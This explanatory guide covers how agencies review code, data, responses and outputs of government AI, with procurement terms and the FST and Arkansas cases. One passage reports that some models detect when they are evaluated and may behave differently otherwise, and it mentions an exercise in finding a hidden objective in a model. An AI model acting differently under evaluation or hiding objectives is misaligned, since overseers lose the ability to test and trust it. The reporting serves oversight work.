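# Technical oversight of government AI: source code review, data review, response probing and output monitoring

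## The four controls and what each one examines

Technical oversight of government AI means examining the AI systems that public agencies use, as distinct from the laws, committees and impact assessments around them. Agencies use these systems to select tax returns for audit, screen benefit claims, summarise case files and answer questions from the public. Some systems follow rules that programmers wrote. Others learned patterns from past records, and the newest are language models, which generate text in reply to text.

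A person responsible for a government AI system can check it in four ways. *Source code review* means reading and analysing the program, including its rules, settings and data processing steps, to find errors or unlawful logic. *Data review* means checking the data the system learned from and the data it receives in use; *input review* covers only the second. *Response probing* means sending the system chosen test cases and comparing its responses with what they should be. *Output monitoring* means recording and checking what the system produces in real use, continuously or by sample.

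All four controls are meant to find faults. A fault is any property that makes a system wrong, unlawful or unfair in use, whether it lies in the code, data, model or procedure. An agency can carry out one control thoroughly and still miss a fault because it lies in a part that the control doesn't examine.

### One application, from form to decision

A hypothetical housing benefit office has too few staff to check every applicant's documents. Its screening system scores each application from 0 to 100 on how likely the claim is to contain an error. A score of 20 or more flags the application for a document check.

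Dana, a cleaner, applies. She declares an income of $1,300 a month and two changes of address in the past two years. The system fetches her pay from a payroll register, which lists it as $300 a week. Ordinary program code then turns these entries into features, the numbers the model works on. It multiplies the weekly pay by 52 and divides by 12, which gives $1,300, and compares this with her declared income to get an income gap of 0 per cent.

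The model is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several numbers into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a fixed starting value and converts the sum into a score:

z = −3 + 0.5 × (address changes) + 0.1 × (income gap in per cent)

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

For Dana, z is −2 and the score is 12. No flag appears, and the caseworker approves the claim without asking for pay slips.

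| Step | What happens to Dana's application | Control that looks there |
|---|---|---|
| Application data | The form and the payroll register supply her income and addresses | Input review |
| Feature calculation | Code converts weekly pay to monthly pay and works out the gap | Source code review |
| Model | Weights learned from past claims combine the features | Data review of the past claims; source code review of the formula |
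| Score | 12, below the threshold of 20 | Response probing with invented applications; output monitoring with real ones |
| Caseworker | Sees no flag and asks for no documents | Output monitoring, if the log links each score to what the caseworker did |
| Decision | Approval | Output monitoring, if someone later establishes whether the claim was correct |

Someone probing the system enters an invented application at the start of this path and reads the score further down. This tests every step in between, but a wrong score does not show which step produced it. The last two rows lie outside the program. If a caseworker refuses every flagged claim without opening the file, the fault is in the procedure, and reading the code will not reveal it.

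### Code, weights and data

Three small changes to the example show why code, weights and data need separate attention. First, suppose a programmer multiplied weekly pay by 4 instead of 52/12. Dana's monthly pay comes out at $1,200, the gap at 7.7 per cent and the score at 23. The system flags her in error, which makes her a false positive. The mistake is in one line of the program, where someone reading the code can find it.

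In another case, the code is correct, but the model is retrained on claims from years when investigators concentrated on people who moved often. Those records show more errors among movers, partly because investigators looked there, so the weight on address changes is 1.0 instead of 0.5. Dana scores 27, even though the code has not changed.

In the third version, the code and weights are unchanged from the start, but the payroll register has switched to fortnightly figures without notice. The program treats the $600 entry as a week's pay, so the gap jumps to 100 per cent and the score rounds to 100.

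Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They determine its behaviour and are separate from its source code. The *AI Guide for Government*, a handbook from the US General Services Administration, describes the common case, in which developers feed in examples with known answers and adjust the weights until the model fits the pattern. Dana's model has two weights and a starting value. A large language model has billions of weights, and the code that runs it shows how the computer multiplies them but not what answer will come out.

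The separation also matters for access, because a reviewer can receive one item without the others. Sources differ on what "white-box" access includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term for access to model weights, and classes source code, training data and logs as "outside-the-box". Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include training data in white-box access. A promise of white-box access therefore leaves unclear whether an auditor will see the training data, so it is safer to list the items.

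Training data and live inputs differ in a similar way. The European Commission's *Article 3*, from the EU AI Act, defines training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as whatever the system receives and bases an output on. The training data behind Dana's score are a fixed set of old claims, so a reviewer can study them once for each version of the model. The inputs arrive daily, and last month's check does not cover the register's new format.

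If Dana appeals in the autumn against a decision made in March, the office needs the code, weights and payroll entry from March. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) requires agencies to apply version control to models and datasets as well as code, but it exempts third-party software products, which it leaves to existing controls.

### Tests before launch and monitoring after it

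Response probing and output monitoring both examine the system's outputs. In probing, the tester picks the cases and knows beforehand what a correct response would look like. For example, the office could submit Dana's application twice, once with two address changes and once with none, and see the score fall from 12 to 5. Someone should decide before running the test whether such a difference would be acceptable.

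Output monitoring uses real cases from the public, and the right answer to a case may come late or never. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, give this as one reason to treat the auditing of live systems as a statistical problem. The benefits office learns whether Dana's claim contained an error only if somebody checks her documents, and nobody did because her score was low. Unless the office also checks a sample of unflagged claims, its records will contain plenty of information about false positives but almost none about the errors the system missed.

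Testing before launch cannot replace monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives several reasons. Testers work in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input to an AI system can produce different outputs. Researchers have also found models that detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times. The last two reasons apply mainly to language models, the report's focus; Dana's model returns 12 every time. The threat to a simple scoring model is drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that makes the system less accurate.

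In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) worked through two public procurement checklists and judged monitoring relatively easy to set up once someone has named a metric. They added that all methods for spotting anomalies depend on first specifying what counts as one. An office that logs every score but has never decided what pattern would worry it is doing little more than storing records.

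Probing continues after deployment, when the Australian standard requires periodic testing alongside monitoring. Running the same set of invented applications through the system each month will show whether its responses have changed.

### What each type of system exposes

How much can be examined with each control depends on how the system works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector AI into five types, and distinguishes two types only where the technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do.

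In a *hand-coded* system, people write the decision rules directly into the program. If Dana's office simply flagged everyone with an income gap above 10 per cent, a reviewer could read that rule in the code. The office applies the rules in the code, even if its manual differs. But thousands of intersecting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and even a clear rule can have effects that its text does not show. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A reviewer needs data about applicants to see that effect. Scholars dispute whether such programs count as AI, and the Australian standard leaves automated decision-making outside its scope, but the label makes no difference to Dana.

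Dana's own system is what the typology calls *glass-box*, meaning that it learned its weights from data but an expert can inspect what it learned. Logistic regressions and decision trees are of this type. Source code review reveals the formula, the weights show which features raise a score, and the old claims help to explain why. The weights and the old claims account for most of the system's behaviour. Even a logistic regression becomes unreadable in practice when it has thousands of variables, so the boundary with the next type is a matter of degree.

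*Black-box* systems, such as deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), are hard even for experts to inspect. A reviewer may have every weight and still be unable to say why Dana scored 23. Auditors therefore have to study the system's behaviour, relying more on response probing and output monitoring. Data review is still possible because organisations typically train these models themselves, on data they control. An agency that bought its scoring model ready-trained may not be able to review the training data.

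Reviewers lose the most access with *general-purpose* systems, which an outside company trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. Suppose the housing office replaces its model with a language model that it reaches through the service of a vendor (a company that supplies an AI system or the service it runs on). The office's program now sends a prompt, made up of instructions and the text of Dana's application, and receives a paragraph in return. Source code review now covers only the office's own program and instructions, and data review covers only the inputs. In 2023, Shen and colleagues asked whether any check of training data could work through access to the model alone.

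According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, an organisation in this position typically has its logs, its prompts, the document store from which the system retrieves text, and records of any actions the system took. It does not have the model's weights or training data. An office that buys a finished product may see only what staff type and what the system returns. The vendor can also update the model without notice, so test results from March may not apply to the model in use in April. Asking the model why it flagged Dana does not solve the problem because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that its explanation reflects the actual basis of the response. An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can at least keep the version fixed, but it still cannot interpret the weights.

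*Agentic* systems, the fifth type, carry out a series of actions instead of returning a single response. One might look up Dana's payroll entry, write to her employer and update her file. A log of final outputs leaves out most of these actions. The Digital Transformation Agency, in an addendum to its standard, tells agencies to monitor agents continuously and suggests covering the sequence of actions, tool use and the agent's memory.

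How far an agency can apply these controls also depends on who built and runs the system. The Digital Transformation Agency tested its standard against real uses across the Australian government and recorded which requirements applied. All of them applied in full to systems built and run in-house. When an agency ran its own system on someone else's pre-trained model, the requirements on data and training became "conditional", meaning that the agency might need the provider's agreement, or rigorous testing and monitoring, to meet them. When an outside company largely built and managed the system, the requirements on evaluation, integration and deployment became conditional too. The monitoring requirements applied in full in every arrangement, but an agency can meet them only if its contract gives it the logs.

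Published research on government AI often makes it hard to tell which of these situations a finding describes. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers and found that 50 gave too little detail to identify the type of system studied.

### Who performs the control

Agency staff, the vendor, an outside auditor, a regulator, an expert in a court case or a journalist may each carry out a control, but they seldom have access to the same material. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually see everything, independent auditors have partial access under agreed conditions, and outside researchers, civil society groups and users see only inputs and outputs. Journalists usually belong to the last group. When an agency buys a system, however, the internal team is the vendor's. Agency staff may then have no more access to the model than a member of the public, while the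 vendor's team has the most access and a commercial interest in what it finds.

Regulators are harder to classify. Vadlamani and colleagues describe them as having partial or full access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the outside regulator as their standard example of someone who sees only inputs and outputs. Both can be right, because access depends on the powers and agreements in each case. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, which sets out enforcement powers in the EU AI Act, authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They get the source code only on a reasoned request, when they need it to judge compliance and when testing and checks on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights. A court expert's access likewise depends on what the court orders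 the parties to disclose, and the dispute may concern a version that the agency has since replaced.

These differences affect what people find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One exercise proves little about benefit systems, but it is consistent with Dana's second score, where the explanation lay in old investigation records that nobody could reconstruct from the program. Rao and colleagues also list who should monitor a deployed system as an unsettled question in the field.

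So the word "reviewed" means little by itself. The housing office could use it truthfully if a vendor's engineer had read the pay conversion code, or if an outside auditor had submitted 500 invented applications without seeing that code. The engineer would know nothing about the weight on address changes, and the auditor might never learn why movers score high. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as the evaluation of evidence against a specified claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. A usable record of a review includes the claim, evidence, scope and criteria, along with the reviewer's name and employer, the items the reviewer had, and the version and date of the system examined.

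## Securing access to code, data and logs before a system is bought

Suppose the housing office buys its screening system instead of building it. Before signing, it can make access to the code, data and logs a condition of the sale, and go to another vendor if the first refuses. A year later, its staff depend on the system and the vendor already has the contract, so the vendor can refuse any access the office forgot to ask for, or charge extra for it.

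Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases or governance in seven US cities. The cities often did not renegotiate contracts, and several employees regretted terms that they saw were weak only after a system had caused harm. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract limited it to five support calls. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could use products that vendors kept behind a paywall.

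### Seven terms to negotiate

A right to inspect the source code should cover the version in use, its settings and the code that prepares the data, including the pay conversion. A vendor that will not open its code to a customer may agree to escrow, in which a neutral company holds a copy and releases it when an event named in the contract occurs. Buyers usually want escrow in case the vendor goes bankrupt. For oversight, the contract has to name other events, such as an appeal or a suspected fault, and require the vendor to deposit every new version.

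The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the US federal purchasing memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, in 2025. It lists rights to code and models produced under the contract as one protection against dependence on a single vendor. These rights help with custom work but not with a product the vendor wrote before the contract, and the memorandum does not mention escrow. Vendors refuse both inspection and escrow often enough that federal inventories ask about code access. When a vendor refuses both, the office has to rely on response probing, which can reveal a wrong score but not the faulty line of code.

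Documentation of the training data helps reviewers when it states where the records came from, which years and population they cover, who labelled them and how cases were selected. From the selection method, reviewers would learn that investigators had concentrated on people who moved often. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors often denied them training data and model weights, and sometimes accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. An office that gets nothing can still run the system on its own closed claims, provided someone has established the right answer for each, and compare the error rates for movers and non-movers. This test would show a disparity but not its cause.

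For response probing, the office needs a test environment, that is, a separate copy of the system where invented applications cannot affect anyone's claim. The copy should run the same version as the live system, and the vendor's terms of service should permit bulk testing. Under M-25-22, agencies must test products before awarding a contract as far as practicable, and vendors must give them the access and time they need for independent evaluation, but the vendor should not have access to the test data.

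If the vendor offers no environment, the office can send it the test cases and ask for the results. A companion memorandum that OMB issued in 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (M-25-21), accepts this method from agencies that lack access to code, models or data. The two memoranda are hard to reconcile on this point, since a vendor that has seen the cases can adjust the system to pass them. The office can limit this problem by using each set of cases once and keeping other sets back. If the system is behind a paywall, a short paid trial with a right to leave is better.

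If the contract lets an agency publish test results, people outside the agency can check its response probing. Under M-25-22, contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing a vendor's testing methods and results internally. An office that wants to show them to another city, or to claimants, has to negotiate permission separately. A vendor that rejects full publication may accept sharing among public bodies, or publication of the error rates without individual responses. The office should in any case keep the rights to the test cases it wrote, so that other agencies can run them.

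Output monitoring depends on logs that the office can export in a format its own software can read. Each entry should include the time, the inputs as the system received them, the score, the system version that produced it, and a case number that links the entry to the caseworker's action. The recorded inputs are also useful for input review. For example, a switch to fortnightly payroll figures would appear as a sudden doubling of pay. Some city employees described vendors that refused to hand over data collected on residents or staff. If the office's own software calls the vendor's service, the office can protect itself by having that software record everything it sends and receives. This does not work when caseworkers type directly into the vendor's website.

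The office also needs notice before the vendor changes the model, with time to rerun its tests and a right to return to the old version. Notice supports all four controls. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards and be rolled back if they fail, and to consider requiring notice of new AI features. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that added AI to products already under contract and would not let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Without notice, the office can submit the same set of applications every week and look for changed scores, but it will miss any change that doesn't affect the scores of those applications.

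The last term, audit rights over subcontractors, applies to the vendor's suppliers. If the product sends Dana's application to a language model run by another firm, an audit clause that binds only the vendor does not cover that model. The vendor therefore has to name its suppliers and write the same rights to information, logs and testing into its agreements with them. Any of the four controls may depend on these rights. A small vendor may be unable to get them from a large model developer. In that case the office can ask for a product built on a downloadable model, which it can test on its own servers, or restrict the system to tasks where staff check every output.

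### Purchases that skip the negotiation

Johnson and colleagues held their interviews between December 2023 and June 2024 and compared the accounts with the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. In the formal process, a city publishes a request for proposals, a committee scores the bids, and the city and the winner agree on a contract. The interviewees described several ways around this process. Local rules let employees buy at their own discretion below a certain price, and free or donated tools always fall below that limit. An employee who buys a subscription with a government card accepts the vendor's standard terms without negotiating. A city can also use a "piggyback" contract, adopting another government's agreement with the vendor, often without renegotiating its terms.

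Governments that use price thresholds to judge risk can overlook the risks of cheap tools. One IT leader recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that lacked proper consent for data collection and could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

The study concludes that most AI reaches governments by such routes. But the researchers did not count purchases, and they recruited through professional contacts, so large cities were overrepresented in the sample. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how often purchases escape review, though they are good evidence of how it happens.

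Some cities review software whatever its price. One requires every employee to open a ticket with the IT department before buying any, and another puts even donated software through its purchasing review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, but its effect depended on the reviewers' authority. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance information was proprietary, that answer was unacceptable under city policy, and the director refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

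A city with few lawyers can start from the templates of the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments. The coalition's vendor agreement is an addendum that requires the vendor to have an incident response plan, remedy AI incidents and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities planned to use individual items from the templates instead of adopting them whole.

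### What vendors disclose about themselves

The coalition also issues the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each form on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

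Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, for answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another 10 got the middle score, typically for naming a type of record without saying which places or people it covered. More than half of the forms, 21, contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure of performance. One vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without a description of the test cases. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset.

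These scores measure what vendors wrote on a largely public form, and some vendors might tell a customer more in private. Many treated the form as marketing because the coalition keeps a searchable registry where buyers look for products. Others could not answer, including companies that build on models such as GPT-4 and said they had no access to information about the original training data. The researchers had volunteered within the coalition, and three of them also wrote the city study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

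Kuehnert and colleagues advise governments to use the form to start a conversation and to get their evidence from audits, pilots or tests. A buyer can also ask a vendor to clarify vague answers. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". Before signing, an office could ask who reviews which cases and what record they keep, and then write the answer into the contract.

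### The trade-secret argument

Vendors often refuse access by claiming that the information is a trade secret. The law generally defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge". Another feared that competitors could obtain anything it wrote to a government through a public records request. Small firms without legal staff felt this risk most. An agency that demands too much access may receive fewer bids.

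The argument is much stronger for some items than for others. A competitor could use source code, prompts and fine-tuning methods to help copy a product, but not an error rate for applicants over 60 or a statement of whether the vendor trains its models on city data. Vendors' refusals to the cities covered both kinds of information.

The office can offer to inspect code and training data in confidence. A reviewer signs a non-disclosure agreement and reads the material on a computer that the vendor controls, without taking a copy. The information keeps its legal protection because the owner has restricted who sees it. Courts have ordered disclosure of code on similar conditions. But the office cannot show Dana the code if she appeals, so the agreement should let the reviewer report conclusions openly and let the office produce the code when a court requires it.

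Escrow may satisfy a vendor that objects to routine inspection but accepts releasing the code after a serious event. However, the agency cannot use escrowed code to find faults before launch, because nobody reads it until something goes wrong. If the vendor distrusts agency staff, or nobody at the agency can read the code, the two sides can appoint an outside expert with no ties to a competitor. The expert answers agreed questions, such as whether the program converts weekly pay correctly. This protects the code well, but the expert may not report a fault that nobody thought to ask about, and the parties have to agree on who pays.

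### What US and EU rules require

The US federal memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include deciding on federal benefits and detecting benefit fraud. Agencies must test a system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight, take feedback from users and the public, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. None of these practices requires anyone to read the source code, but the impact assessment must summarise the data used in the system and their fitness for purpose, which is difficult if the vendor has disclosed nothing about training data.

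Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year. The memorandum excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it would not cover a hand-coded benefits program even if it affected as many people as Dana's model.

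M-25-22 applies to federal contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to renewal options exercised after that date. These contracts must let the agency evaluate performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. The memorandum exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, although city employees found new AI features in such software especially hard to disable. Neither memorandum binds cities or states.

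The General Services Administration added its own contract clause in October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued the clause as a deviation from acquisition regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the clause included changes industry groups had requested and had an effective date of 19 October.

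The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include some that control access to essential public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. If the housing office bought a system, it would be the deployer.

- **Data:** Article 10 requires providers to train, validate and test models on data that meet set quality criteria. For systems without a trained model, the criteria apply only to the test data. Under Article 26, deployers must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.
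- **Logs:** Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for Dana's autumn appeal against a decision made in March, so the contract should set a longer period.
- **Monitoring:** Deployers must monitor the system in use under Article 26, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after sale.

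The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This does not give the agency a right to audit those suppliers.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems start on the same later dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the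 full text of the Act.

Systems already in use on the new start date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits system that goes live in early 2027 and keeps its design could therefore run for more than three years before these duties apply. During that time, the office's access to code, data and logs will depend mainly on its contract.

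## Reviewing source code

Suppose the housing office has won the right to inspect its vendor's code, and the vendor sends a folder of files. Reading the whole scoring file would show a reviewer how the program calculates a score, but the threshold might be in another file, and the office might be running a different version of the code. The procedure below deals with both problems and works the same way for a program that the office wrote itself.

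### The review, step by step

The reviewer starts by obtaining the source code and everything a programmer needs to turn it into a working program, including outside libraries, build instructions, settings files and any tables in which the program looks up values. In *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews*, a statement to a US federal court, software experts Adams and Matthews (2021) treat a copy that the reviewer can build and run as the minimum for useful access. They also ask for development records. A list of past bugs and changes shows where the programmers had trouble, and the absence of such a list is also a finding.

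The reviewer next checks that the reviewed code is the version in use. The reviewer builds the program and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. If it matches the hash of the file on the live server, the two programs are identical. A mismatch may be harmless, because build tools often insert the date. In that case the vendor can build and install a fresh copy while the reviewer watches. The reviewer also needs to compare the settings. When the program runs on the vendor's servers, the office can at least run logged applications through the reviewed copy and check whether the scores match. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a murder case before the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, the advocacy group Upturn pointed out that the prosecution's DNA software was newer than every study cited for its reliability.

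The reviewer then lists the legal rules and notes the lines of code and settings that apply each one. The list has to come from the law as well as the office manual, since a program can follow official policy and still be unlawful, as Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme was. Next, the reviewer takes each step in the code that can change a result and looks for the rule that authorises it. This second pass is slow, but it can catch steps that no document mentions.

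Automated tools help reviewers find programming errors, but they don't check whether the code applies housing law correctly. Static analysis examines the code without running it and can find certain kinds of mistake, measure complexity and show which lines the tests never reach. In dynamic analysis, the reviewer runs the program, often one line at a time, and watches the values change.

The reviewer sees how the code affects real decisions by rerunning closed claims for which staff have established the right answer. Invented cases should cover the boundaries, such as a score of exactly 20 or an applicant with no income. A reviewer who has read the code can also design a case that runs a particular line.

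The written findings should give the program version, the lines at fault, the rule they break and an example. They should also state how many past decisions the fault changed. The office can work this out by running the old and corrected programs on its logged applications, which also shows whom it needs to contact.

### Eight lines that break a written rule

Suppose the office's policy covers applicants who are missing from the payroll register. For them, the system must count the income gap as zero, and the caseworker must ask for one pay slip. The program contains these lines:

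```
1  function weekly_pay(applicant):
2      record = register.find(applicant)
3      if record is missing: return 0
4      return record.amount

5  monthly_pay = weekly_pay(applicant) * 52 / 12
6  income_gap = 100 * abs(declared_pay - monthly_pay) / declared_pay
7  score = model(address_changes, income_gap)
8  if score >= settings.flag_at: flag(applicant)
```

Dana has just moved to a cleaning company that has not yet reported her pay. Line 3 returns 0, so the program treats her as earning nothing. Her declared income of $1,300 produces a gap of 100 per cent, and her score rounds to 100. Under the policy, the gap would be zero and the score 12.

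| Written rule | Where the program applies it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Convert weekly pay to monthly pay | Line 5 | Correct |
| If there is no register record, count the gap as zero | Line 3 returns zero pay, and line 6 turns it into a gap | Contradicts the policy |
| If there is no register record, ask for a pay slip | Nowhere | Missing |
| Flag scores of 20 or more | Line 8 and the settings file | Correct if the live setting is 20 |

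A programmer may have written line 3 just to stop the program from crashing. Lines 1 to 4 could easily be in a different file from the rest, and someone who had only the second file would see nothing wrong. A static analysis tool would probably not flag line 3 either, though it might flag line 6, which divides by zero when an applicant declares no income. Rerunning closed claims would expose the fault in line 3 only if they included an applicant who had been missing from the register.

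### New York City's DNA software

The Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) shows how a small change of this sort can go unnoticed. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, whose laboratory analyses DNA for criminal cases, developed FST in 2010 for samples that mix the DNA of two or three people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if an unknown person did instead. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplies them together.

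A state commission approved FST based on the laboratory's tests on 439 mixtures of known composition. The laboratory began using it on cases in April 2011, almost immediately found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote parts of it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory ran a "performance check" before resuming casework that July, but did not repeat the full validation or tell the commission. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reported that the check covered only twelve samples and that the new code discarded data in two of them.

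For each of four population groups, the function responsible added up the frequencies of the genetic variants found at a locus. If the total reached 97 per cent in any group, the program left that locus out of the calculation without notifying the analyst, whether the evidence there counted for or against the suspect. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) describes the same rule.

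For years the laboratory refused defence lawyers' requests for the code, which it called proprietary. In July 2016, a federal judge ruled that the code was relevant in a gun possession case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, and the defence received it under a protective order that restricted who could see it. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed it. In Wright State University's *Wright State computer science student playing key role in DNA software debate* (2018), he said that the review produced a different result from the one in the laboratory's validation study. He also found the function, which contradicted the method the laboratory had described in sworn testimony and published papers.

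By then, the function had been in use for about five years. The public learned the details in October 2017, when the judge lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request. The laboratory estimated that it had used FST in about 1,350 cases.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect by running the released program with it switched on and off. The team included Adams and two lawyers from public defence organisations. The function discarded data in 104 of the laboratory's own 439 mixtures. A laboratory official had said in an affidavit that the change did not affect the program's methodology and so needed no new approval. That is hard to accept, because the change altered the calculation for almost a quarter of the validation samples.

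The harm to innocent people is less clear. The team chose 40 affected mixtures and compared them with 700 people who had contributed to none of them. In five of these 28,000 comparisons, the function turned a correct exclusion or a neutral result into false evidence against someone. The authors conclude that it skewed results towards false inclusion. But about as many results moved the other way, and their tables show 23 false inclusions both with the function on and with it off. The experiment shows that the function could change the evidence against a particular defendant, but not that it increased the number of people falsely implicated.

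Elson, the assistant prosecutor in the New Jersey case, argued in a brief that testing, not source code review, had uncovered the problems in FST. This is true of the original mathematical error, which the laboratory found itself. But outsiders discovered the discarding step only after Adams received the code, and they then needed tests to measure its effect. The laboratory replaced FST with a commercial program in January 2017. The New Jersey court treated the review as the reason for the change, but the laboratory continued to defend FST.

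### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. For decades nurses judged how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a case history from the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. The algorithm used each person's answers to a standard assessment to place them in a group, which determined their hours.

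The switch affected about 8,000 people. In KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, said that about half of those eligible had their care cut. That figure comes from one side of the lawsuit, but a 2016 order by federal judge D.P. Marshall describes individual cuts to the care of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease.

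Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. They accused the state of hiding the algorithm from public input and oversight, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). The litigation also exposed errors in how the software coded people's medical conditions. Because the system sorts people into groups, one wrongly coded diagnosis can put a person in a group that receives fewer hours, and that person sees only the new total.

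interRAI, a nonprofit group of health researchers, designed the assessment and licensed its tools to software vendors. When the designer and the vendor are separate, a reviewer looking for a coding error needs the designer's specification, the vendor's program, and some completed assessments to work through by hand. A nurse who knows the recipients can also help by picking out results that make no clinical sense.

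In May 2018 the state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm, so the errors had been in live use for at most about two and a half years. Associated Press (2018) reported that the judge based the order on the state's failure to give adequate public notice before adopting the algorithm, rather than on the errors. The ruling did not bring back the old system. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a federal official soon told Arkansas it could not let nurses allocate hours at their own discretion.

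### Whether disclosed code makes an agency accountable

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, 2017) argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. It is not sufficient because even experts cannot always predict a complex program's behavior from its code, and because an agency might disclose one program and use another.

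An agency can prove some facts about a program without disclosing it. Before making any decisions, it can publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the program's contents without revealing them. Later it can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Using both, the agency could prove to Dana that the program it had committed to produced her score and everyone else's. She still would not know whether the program's rules were lawful unless the agency also proved that they met some stated requirement.

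If the laboratory had sealed the version of FST that the commission approved, the program it used after the 2011 rewrite would not have matched, and the commission could have asked why. If the laboratory had reported the change honestly, the commission could have learned about the discarded data without reading any code. But the laboratory neither reported the change nor let outsiders test the program, so an outsider could find the function only by reviewing the code. Adams, the reviewer, worked under a protective order, so the code did not need to be public.

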